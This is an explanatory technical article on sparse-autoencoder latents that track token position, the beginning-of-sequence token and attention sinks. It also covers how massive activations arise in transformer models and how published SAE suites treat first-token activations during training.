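# Position, beginning-of-sequence and attention-sink latents in sparse autoencoders

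## Sparse autoencoders, token position and the first token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activations down into many simpler components, called latents. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, train SAEs in the hope that each latent will match something a person can name, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. Language models read text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many latents do match something a person can name, but others respond to where a token is in the text and hardly at all to what the text says. Some of these vary with the token's position, some fire on the marker that opens the text, and some fire on the few tokens that draw most of the model's attention.

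### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\mathbf{h}_i)$$

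Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the token's vector as it enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is everything the block does, including rescaling its input. The running sum is the residual stream. It has 768 coordinates per token in GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 2019) and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Because blocks only add to the stream, a very large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in several Llama and Qwen models.

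Later layers receive the output of earlier layers only through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to look for features. Most SAEs for larger models are trained on its activations.

### What an SAE computes

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a suite of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. A suite is a released set of SAEs that covers many or all layers of one model. Each SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ coordinates, encodes it as $M$ latent activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and decodes these back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

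$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{c}$$

Training sets the encoder matrix $E$, the decoder matrix $D$ and the two constant vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$.

Latent $i$ therefore has two directions. Its row of $E$ is the encoder direction, and the latent fires more strongly the more $\mathbf{x}$ points that way. Its column of $D$ is the decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. Much of the literature calls these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model may represent, since a latent is not guaranteed to correspond to such a concept.

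Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a price for using many latents at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The second norm counts the nonzero entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Gemma Scope uses this loss. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to establish the method, penalised the sum of the activations instead (an L1 penalty).

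The function $\sigma$ determines which latents fire, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, so sparsity has to come from the penalty. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so every token has the same limit on active latents. JumpReLU zeroes values below a threshold learned separately for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

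L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. The densities of all latents in an SAE add up to its L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has an average density of about 0.4%. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense when its density is above 10%, which is about 25 times the average in this example.

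Density is only a rough guide to position-related latents. A latent that tracks a token's distance from the start of its sentence may well be dense. One that fires only on the first token of each 1,024-token context has a density of about 0.1%, so density alone doesn't distinguish it from a latent for a rare topic.

### How position enters the model

Attention and feed-forward blocks do not account for word order on their own, so model designers usually supply it in one of two ways.

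GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings. Training produces one vector for every position in the context, and the model adds it to the vector of whatever token stands there. Before the first layer, then, the residual stream is exactly a sum of a token part and a position part:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{tok}} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{pos}}$$

An SAE that reads this sum can find position in it directly, since position vectors are literally among the ingredients.

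Llama and Gemma models use rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the residual stream. They act inside attention, where each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and where the inner product of one token's query with another's key decides how much the first draws on the second. The rotary scheme splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Writing $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score between a query at $m$ and a key at $n$ is

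$$(R_m\mathbf{q})^\top (R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{n-m}\,\mathbf{k}$$

*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) and *Translution* (2025) both explain that rotary position embeddings encode only the difference between two tokens' positions. The rotations therefore have the same effect on attention between tokens at positions 7 and 10 as between tokens at 1,007 and 1,010.

An SAE on a rotary model may still find traces of absolute position, because a model can learn absolute position without being given it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models with no positional encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, their model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for an otherwise identical model with learned position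 embeddings. They then trained small classifiers to predict a token's absolute position from its vector at each layer. The classifier did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned position embeddings.

Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Later tokens have more predecessors, so a model that can register the difference can estimate position. When they left position embeddings out of a model without a causal mask, perplexity was 147, against about 4 with the embeddings. The result shows that the mask is enough to convey position, but not that Gemma or Llama gets position that way, because those models use rotary embeddings and none of the models tested did.

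### Causal attention and the BOS token

An attention head is one of many units in an attention block that work in parallel. For token $i$, it computes a score $s_{ij}$ with each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw})}$$

The head's output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, using these weights. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a head cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when no token holds useful information for it. Reducing the weight on one token must increase the total weight on the others. The first token can attend only to itself, so $\alpha_{11} = 1$ in every head.

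In many models, the first token is a special token called BOS (beginning-of-sequence). It has no textual content, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds it before the text. Llama and Mistral models use a BOS token, but Qwen and Pythia do not (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Position Zero Special?*). Other special tokens include the end-of-sequence token, the padding that fills up short texts, and the markers that separate the turns of a chat.

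When a BOS token comes first, its vector at any given layer is identical in every text, because its embedding is always the same and the causal mask hides everything after it. If an SAE's training data includes this token's activations, the same vector appears once per context.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). The sink is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that almost 80% of all attention went to the BOS token for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model.

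*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate of the residual stream whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. On short sentences, LLaMA2-7B produced at most four such values among about 40,000, always in the same two coordinates. The largest was about 2,000, when the median was 0.2.

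Tokens that carry massive activations also tend to be attention sinks, partly because each block rescales its input. A massive activation is a value in a vector, while an attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights. Sun and colleagues (2026) could suppress either one without losing the other or harming the model's predictions. Content tokens, which make up most of any text, are tokens that are neither special nor carriers of massive activations.

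### Three kinds of latent

A position latent is one whose activation tracks the token's place in the context, paragraph or sentence. The clearest examples come from an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's residual stream before the first layer, where each activation is just the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme, reports about 50 position latents among the SAE's 24,576. A typical one is inactive for most of the context, rises and falls over one stretch of neighbouring positions, and hardly changes when the words there change. In Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings, Sun and colleagues (2025) found latents that track distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input.

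A BOS latent fires mainly on the BOS token or the first position. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 and found 62 latents that fire almost exclusively there, which seems like a lot for one position. When they retrained the SAE from a different random initialization, only about 3% of them reappeared.

A sink latent fires on attention-sink tokens at any position. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) follows the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." token by token through several models. The prominent sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. A latent that fired on those two tokens and none of the other six would be a sink latent. Topic and position would not explain its firing, and neither would token identity, because the second full stop is the same token as the first.

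These definitions overlap, and in many models they apply to the same token. In normal use of Llama 3.1, the BOS token is in the first position and is the sink. The research note on GPT-2 also describes latents dedicated to each of the first few positions. One that fires at the first position is both a position latent and a BOS latent. It probably also counts as a sink latent, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found GPT-2's massive activations only on the starting token.

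Models differ in whether the first position remains an attention sink without the BOS token. Peng and colleagues removed the token and counted how many attention heads still gave the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. For Llama-3.1-8B the share fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, so an ordinary first word can serve as the sink. For Mistral-7B it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that Mistral's massive activations appear on the first full stop when there is no BOS token. With BOS at the start, they appear on BOS instead. With BOS inserted somewhere after the first full stop, they appear on both tokens. Being first is therefore not enough for a token to carry massive activations in Mistral. In Llama-2, they depend on the starting position and not on the BOS token. Llama-2's training data may explain this. According to *Efficient Streaming Language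 Models with Attention Sinks*, its developers added BOS before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a more or less random token.

A latent that fires on the first token of every ordinary Llama text could be responding to the BOS token, to the first position or to the attention sink. No amount of ordinary text can distinguish these explanations, so testing them requires different inputs.

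### Why a catalogue has trouble with them

A catalogue of latents is a browsable list with an entry for each latent in an SAE. Bricken and colleagues published one for the 4,096 latents of their main SAE, with examples of text on which each fires. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts catalogues for many SAEs. An entry there typically has an index number, sample texts and a short explanation that a language model usually writes from the samples. Writing all the explanations by hand would be impractical, since Gemma Scope alone has more than 30 million latents.

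A catalogue is meant to let readers look up what a latent responds to, or search for latents that respond to a given subject. Bricken and colleagues say that a useful latent should be active under conditions that can be described in a way that makes sense across varied data. A position latent easily meets this criterion, because "fires at positions 40 to 45" is a short, exact description that anyone can check. But a catalogue entry shows passages of text, and the passages for this latent might be a recipe, a court ruling and some computer code that share only a token position, which isn't printed in the text. An explainer that looks for a shared subject will either find none or mistake a coincidence in the sample for one.

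Searching by keyword does not help much either. In Neuronpedia's entry for latent 6412 of a GPT-2 SAE that reads from the same place, one explanation mentions "positions", but in the sense of stances that people take. A second explanation, by a different language model, is about positive actions and outcomes.

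## Checking a model for massive activations and attention sinks

Models differ in how they process the first token, so a latent that fires there can have different causes in different models. Before training or interpreting an SAE, it helps to know which tokens carry massive activations, which tokens act as attention sinks, and whether either set changes when the BOS token is missing. These checks require only the model and some ordinary text.

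### What to record

The check runs every passage in a sample of text twice, once with the BOS token in front and once without. The sample can be fairly small. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) located massive activations with 100 samples from RedPajama, an open training dataset. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* used 100 texts from each of five domains, including Python code and multilingual text, which helps avoid mistaking a pattern peculiar to one kind of writing for a general one.

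For each token, after each layer, record:

- the norm (length) of its residual-stream vector
- its largest coordinate in absolute value and the index of that coordinate, with the layer's median value for comparison
- the average attention it receives in each head.

The next step is to list the tokens with activations far larger than the rest, along with their text and position. Owen and colleagues separated tokens at the first position from all others because massive activations in the two groups differ greatly in scale. It also helps to record the coordinate's index, since a large value that appears on the same few coordinates in unrelated texts is unlikely to reflect what the texts are about. In Llama 3 8B, the large values fall on coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062.

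Using float16 can distort the measurement because some activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed the format's largest value, about 65,500, and become infinite. Owen and colleagues ran those models in 32-bit precision. GPT-2 uses the same token ID for BOS and end-of-sequence, so a search for BOS in joined documents may also find the boundaries between them.

A check at a single layer can miss massive activations. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied for *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, these activations rise sharply in one or two early blocks, then stay nearly level until they drop close to the end. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they rise in the feed-forward block of layer 2 and drop in that of layer 31. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they rise in layer 7 and drop in layers 35 and 36. An SAE suite that covers every layer of such a model therefore includes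 a few SAEs whose input has no massive activations.

### Published thresholds

For massive activations, the usual test is still the 2024 definition: a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. For attention sinks, Sun and colleagues first average the attention that token $k$ receives in one head over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,k}$$

$A_{t,k}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $k$. A head has a sink if some token in the first half of the text has $\alpha_k$ above 0.3, and the model's sink ratio is the share of its heads that have one. The texts are 64 tokens long. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and its predecessors, the first token's $\alpha_k$ would be about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that value.

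This average is biased against late tokens because the causal mask stops earlier tokens from attending to them, but the sum is still divided by $T$. In a 64-token text, token 46 can receive attention from only 19 tokens, so its score can't exceed 19/64, just under 0.3. A better score for finding sinks anywhere in a text divides by the number of tokens after $k$ and excludes $k$'s attention to itself. The study of hybrid models uses this score. Scores near the end of a text are then noisy because they average over very few tokens.

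Reporting a model's largest and median activations is safer than reporting only whether it has massive activations. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One, trained with a method that limits the variance of the weights, had a largest activation of 235 and a median of 0.2, so it still met the definition. Another had a largest activation of 1,512 and a median of 3.1. They also class that model as having massive activations, although its reported maximum is only about 490 times its reported median.

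### How a token becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues worked out the mechanism mainly in Llama 2 7B and found the same outline in other Llama and Qwen models. It begins with the causal mask. Since the first token attends only to itself, the queries and keys make no difference, and its attention output reduces to

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{attn}}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_i W_O^{(i)\top} W_V^{(i)\top}\mathbf{h} = W_{VO}^\top\,\mathbf{h}$$

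where $\mathbf{h}$ is the token's normalised vector and $W_V^{(i)}$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $i$. The sum is one fixed matrix, so the attention block applies the same linear map to the first token of every text. Through training, that map comes to turn the first token towards one particular direction, almost regardless of which token it is.

To test how general this is, Sun and colleagues placed every token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the lowest share among seven models was 98.4%. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't develop massive activations at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in the training data.

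Next comes the feed-forward block. In these models it computes

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{h}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h})\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. For tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU has almost no effect. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $\mathbf{h}$. In a few coordinates, a single trigger direction $\mathbf{s}$ dominates the sum:

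$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{ffn}}(\mathbf{h})_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}^\top\mathbf{h})^2$$

The output grows with the square of the token's alignment with $\mathbf{s}$, and $\lambda_k$ is unusually large in these coordinates. For example, in a model with 4,096 coordinates, a normalised vector has length 64. A vector at 60 degrees to $\mathbf{s}$ has a projection of 32, while a vector in a random direction typically has a projection of about 1. Since 32 squared is 1,024, the block would write a value about a thousand times larger for the first vector. The affected coordinates become large together, in nearly fixed proportions, because they all have nearly the same trigger direction.

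This kind of feed-forward block produces massive activations efficiently, but models can produce them without it. Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with other designs. One model replaced all the feed-forward blocks with attention blocks and still reached activations of 637, compared with 3,818 for the standard design. Its activations built up over several layers.

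The residual stream then carries the large values forward, and every later attention block normalises its input before using it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 2,000 and the rest are about 0.2, similar to the values in Llama 2 7B. After normalisation, the large coordinate is about 64 and the others are about 0.006. Normalisation therefore removes almost all the differences between this token and another with the same massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, such tokens point in different directions before the jump and in almost the same direction after it, with cosine similarities close to 1.

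A token's key is a linear function of this normalised vector, so the key is nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens' keys typically vary along only one or two of the 128 dimensions in each head. A head develops a sink when its queries lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other tokens. Other heads continue to attend by content. Small heads seem to have too few dimensions to separate the sink tokens' keys from those of other tokens. In the models Sun and colleagues trained, the sink ratio was 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head and 46.0% with 128.

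Full stops and newlines can go through the same process at later positions. Their embeddings align with the learned scaling factors of the normalisation step, so their normalised vectors are unusually long in the first layers. Many heads then give such a token a large attention weight on itself, whatever came before it. Its attention output is therefore close to what it would be if the token were the only one in the sequence, and the same linear map turns that output towards the trigger direction.

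That account explains why a full stop can become a sink, but not why only the first full stop in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." becomes a prominent one.

### Spare attention or a collapsed representation

The mechanism explains how a trained model produces a sink, but not why training leads to one. One long-standing explanation is that softmax forces a head to attend to something even when no token is useful, and a token with a constant key and little effect on the output is a suitable target. Barbero and colleagues argue that a head might do better to contribute little because too much mixing between tokens blurs their representations, and a sink limits the mixing.

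Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, dispute the softmax explanation. They studied Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, and traced its massive activations to a single layer, layer 7. Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as long as any other. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward block gives the first token a much larger output than the others, and the feed-forward block amplifies it further. From then on, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input and hardly changes through the middle layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that this nearly constant vector, rather than softmax, causes the sink. In support, they show that blanking out some of the first token's coordinates before it enters attention weakens the sink.

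In Shi and colleagues' own data, the sink is already visible in layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activation. They acknowledge this and suggest that the first token's direction had become rigid earlier. If so, the sink cannot have begun with the massive activation.

Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the dispute, because they changed one part of the model at a time and retrained it. The table shows some of their 7-billion-parameter models.

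| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate (DynamicTanh) instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
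| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With extra normalisation or DynamicTanh, massive activations shrink but the sinks remain, so sinks can occur without massive activations. Owen and colleagues found a similar result in their smaller Llama model, where DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and attention still gathered on a few tokens, though less strongly. Massive activations are also not enough to produce sinks, since in the last row, without a loss on early positions, they grew tenfold while most sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that heads use the sink mainly to ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough.

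The gating results support the spare-attention explanation. A gate lets the model reduce a head's output directly. When the gate could do this separately for each token, sinks almost disappeared and perplexity did not rise. Sinks remained nearly intact when the gate did not depend on the input. However, all these models kept softmax, so the experiment shows what heads use sinks for but does not show that softmax alone produces them.

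The findings of Shi and colleagues are good evidence about how Qwen3-4B forms its sink, but they don't rule out spare attention as the reason training favours a sink. The models with DynamicTanh are also evidence against massive activations as a general cause of sinks. A weaker version of Shi and colleagues' claim could still hold, namely that a sink requires a nearly constant key, however the model produces it. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token still served as a stable reference point, though Sun and colleagues did not identify how.

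### Differences between models

Owen and colleagues tested 18 models with and without BOS. The table gives the perplexity of ten of these models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS | Massive activations without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.14 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 | No |
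| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 | Yes, but smaller |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 14.35 | Yes, but smaller |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 9.07 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 7.28 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.22 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | 5.73 | No |

Gemma models depend on the BOS token itself. Without it, Gemma 7B and the two Gemma 2 models have no massive activations and predict text far worse. SAE training data collected from Gemma 2 without BOS therefore comes from a model that isn't working properly.

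Removing the beginning-of-sequence token barely changes Llama 3.2's perplexity, which fits the finding that nearly any Llama token develops massive activations at the first position. Mistral's perplexity also barely changes, even though its massive activations move to the first full stop.

Large activations aren't always important. When Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appeared, GPT-2's perplexity rose only from 30.42 to 30.57, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 9.07 to 6,249. OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations under the usual definition, with or without BOS, but it could still have attention sinks, so the attention measurements are still needed.

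Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models are also unusual in that their largest activations keep growing from layer to layer instead of levelling off. Owen and colleagues suspect this is because these models normalise both the input and the output of each block, but Sun and colleagues found that normalising the output made massive activations much smaller. One possible explanation is that the output normalisation has its own learned scaling factors, which could enlarge the same coordinate at every layer. Measuring a model's activations is therefore more reliable than inferring them from its architecture.

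The search should also cover ordinary words, not just first tokens and punctuation. Owen and colleagues found massive activations on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon-7B.

Some designs give each head its own sink, a learned key and value that belong to no token. Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and their one-billion-parameter Llama model this way. In GPT-2, the massive activations became much smaller, and the extra key received a large share of the attention. In the Llama model, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512, and heads attended to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6 before returning to the BOS token. The attention record for such a model needs a column for the extra key, because the weights on the real tokens no longer add up to one.

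Hybrid models replace most attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them. The hybrid study found that massive activations in these models peak just before each remaining full-attention layer, and fall less between peaks when those layers are closer together. In 1.3-billion-parameter models built on Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, the activations between peaks averaged 18.4% of peak height when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 77.8% when one in three did. Two SAEs from neighbouring layers of a hybrid model may therefore have very different inputs at the same token.

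The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for each full-attention layer and gates the output of full attention. In the study's own training runs, such a gate made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. A weak peak could fall below the usual threshold and still appear at the same place in every text.

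In a hybrid model, the token with the largest activation often changes from one layer to the next, so picking the token by activation size can mix measurements from several tokens. The study instead picks the token that receives the highest average attention weight from later tokens, across all heads and full-attention layers. It then tracks that token's largest coordinate through every layer.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens. Each token attends to only 16 blocks, chosen separately for each group of heads. When writing the GPU code, Lai, Xu and colleagues had to allow for a single early block that nearly every token selects. This suggests that attention still gathers near the start of the text, although it is an engineering remark and not a measurement of sinks. For a model with this kind of attention,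 it makes sense to record how often each block is selected as well as the attention weights inside it.

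## Choosing which tokens to train on

After identifying the tokens whose residual-stream vectors are far longer than the rest, anyone training an SAE on the model has to decide whether to include those vectors in the training data. Each text has only a few of them, but they have a large effect on a squared-error loss. Published SAE suites differ in how they handle them.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary tokens at some layer have vectors of norm 100 and the first token's vector has norm 3,000. Their squared norms are then 10,000 and 9,000,000. In a 1,024-token context, the squared norms of the other 1,023 tokens sum to 10,230,000, so the first token accounts for about 47% of the total. In a 128-token context, it accounts for about 88%.

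| | First token dropped | 1,024-token context | 128-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token's share of total squared norm | 0% | 47% | 88% |
| Mean norm | 100 | 103 | 123 |
| Root-mean-square norm | 100 | 137 | 283 |
| Ordinary token's squared norm after scaling the mean squared norm to 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Suppose an SAE misses 10% of every token's squared norm. Its squared error is 1,000 on an ordinary token of norm 100 and 900,000 on a first token of norm 3,000, so the first token adds as much to the loss as 900 ordinary ones. If the first token is BOS, its vector never changes, so the SAE can learn it early and bring the error close to zero. The error is harder to remove for a sink whose vector varies slightly. Missing even 1% of its squared norm adds as much to the loss as missing 10% on 90 ordinary tokens.

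The long vector also distorts normalisation. Raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so trainers usually multiply all activations at a layer by one number, which lets them use the same training settings for every layer. Lieberum and colleagues choose that number so that the mean squared norm is 1. If the first token stays in the data, an ordinary token's squared norm becomes 0.53 in the long context and 0.12 in the short one. Its reconstruction error shrinks by the same factor, but the penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent does not, so the penalty on ordinary tokens is in effect 1.9 or 8 times heavier. An SAE trained this way would use fewer latents per ordinary token than expected for its $\lambda$, and changing the context length would change its sparsity.

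He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, scale by the mean norm instead:

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|_2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of coordinates, so the average vector has a norm of 64 after scaling in this model. As the table shows, one long vector changes the mean norm much less than the mean square. Llama Scope also uses TopK, which has no $\lambda$ whose effect depends on the scale. $S$ is a single number, so the ratio of 30 to 1 stays the same. Llama Scope describes this step as giving the input a norm of $\sqrt{D}$, which could suggest that each vector is scaled separately.

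### What the suites leave out

| Suite | Activations left out of training | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, base models | BOS, end-of-sequence, padding | One number, mean squared norm of 1 |
| Gemma Scope, instruction-tuned model | The prefix that opens the user's turn | Same |
| Llama Scope | Begin-of-text and end-of-text | One number, mean norm of $\sqrt{D}$ |
| Gemma Scope 2, base models | Same as Gemma Scope, by reference | One number, mean squared norm of 1 |
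| Gemma Scope 2, chat models | None stated | Same |
| Qwen Scope | Vectors with extremely large norms | None stated |

Llama Scope and Gemma Scope both discard the activations of special tokens based on token identity. Llama Scope cuts each document to 1,024 tokens, adds the begin-of-text token at the start, runs the model, and then discards that token's activations. If the token were left out of the input, Llama's massive activations would move to the first word of the text, where this rule would miss them, and Gemma 2 would stop predicting text properly.

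To train SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues put user-turn markers before ordinary pretraining documents and model-turn markers after them. They trained on every position except the user prefix, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. They kept the model-turn markers, so these SAEs could learn latents for them.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they describe the training of *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite for the Gemma 3 models, only where it differs from that of the first Gemma Scope. They mention no new exclusion rule for the base models, so the old one presumably applies. The rule for the chat SAEs is less clear. These SAEs start as copies of the base SAEs and are trained further on real conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models. The earlier rule of dropping the user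 prefix suited documents with a single prefix at the start, but a conversation with several turns has such markers throughout. McDougall and colleagues don't say whether they dropped all of them, only the first, or none.

Anyone interpreting a latent that fires on turn markers in these chat SAEs should first compare the SAE's relative error on the markers and on ordinary words. A much larger error on the markers would suggest that the SAE was not trained on them. In that case, the latent's response to the markers would be a side effect of what it learned from other tokens.

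*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, using TopK with 50 or 100 active latents. To keep training stable, the team removed activations with extremely large norms, which appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Qwen models have no BOS token, so dropping BOS would have removed nothing, which may be why the team filtered by norm. Delisle and Tan point out that the threshold is unspecified.

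The missing threshold matters because Qwen3-8B has massive activations only from layer 7 until close to the end. A norm-based filter would probably keep the first token when training the SAEs for layers 1 to 6 and remove it for most of the later ones. The filter alone could produce a catalogue with a first-token latent at layer 5 and none at layer 8, which a reader might mistake for evidence that the model had stopped representing the first position. In Qwen3.5, whose massive activations rise and fall between full-attention layers, the filter could remove a token at one layer and keep it at the next.

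### Weighing the options

Keeping every token is the only choice that trains the SAE on every kind of token it will later be applied to. It also lets BOS and sink latents form normally. It has the drawbacks shown in the worked example, and Delisle and Tan found that first-token latents are unstable between training runs, so a catalogue of them would describe one training run more than the model.

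Dropping tokens by identity is simple, exact and reproducible from a list of token IDs. It works well when BOS is the only token whose vector has a very large norm. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that removing the first position cut the share of variance along the largest direction from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, doing the same left that share at 99.7%, so vectors at other positions must also have very large norms.

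Any identity rule is weak at those other positions. Full stops and newlines can become sinks, and a rule that names only special tokens leaves them in. Adding the full stop to the list would be a poor remedy, because the SAE would then train on no full stops at all, and most of them are ordinary tokens. In the worked example, a single remaining full stop with norm 3,000 would restore the 47%. Gemma Scope 2 probably has this problem, since even some ordinary words have massive activations in two of the Gemma 3 models it covers.

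An identity rule also causes a problem for users, because the published SAE still accepts the BOS vector, which it was never trained on. Gemma Scope's latents fire when their score passes a fixed threshold, and the score grows with the length of the vector. In the example, a latent whose encoder direction has a cosine of only 0.02 with the first token gets a score of 60 (for a direction of length 1, ignoring the constant term). On an ordinary token, it would need a cosine of 0.6 to score as high. Many latents for unrelated topics may therefore fire strongly on BOS. Llama Scope has the same weakness because He and colleagues convert their TopK SAEs to a fixed threshold after training. Users of either suite can avoid this by masking the same tokens that the trainers dropped.

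Dropping tokens by norm removes long vectors at any position, including delimiter sinks and the occasional ordinary word. It requires a threshold, and a fixed number that suits one layer will be wrong at another, so a multiple of each layer's median norm is safer. In the example, ten times the median would be 1,000, far from both groups. Real distributions may have no such gap, and if the filter cuts into the upper end of ordinary tokens, it removes content and the loss won't be visible in the catalogue. The SAE also has much less chance to learn sink latents, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to study them.

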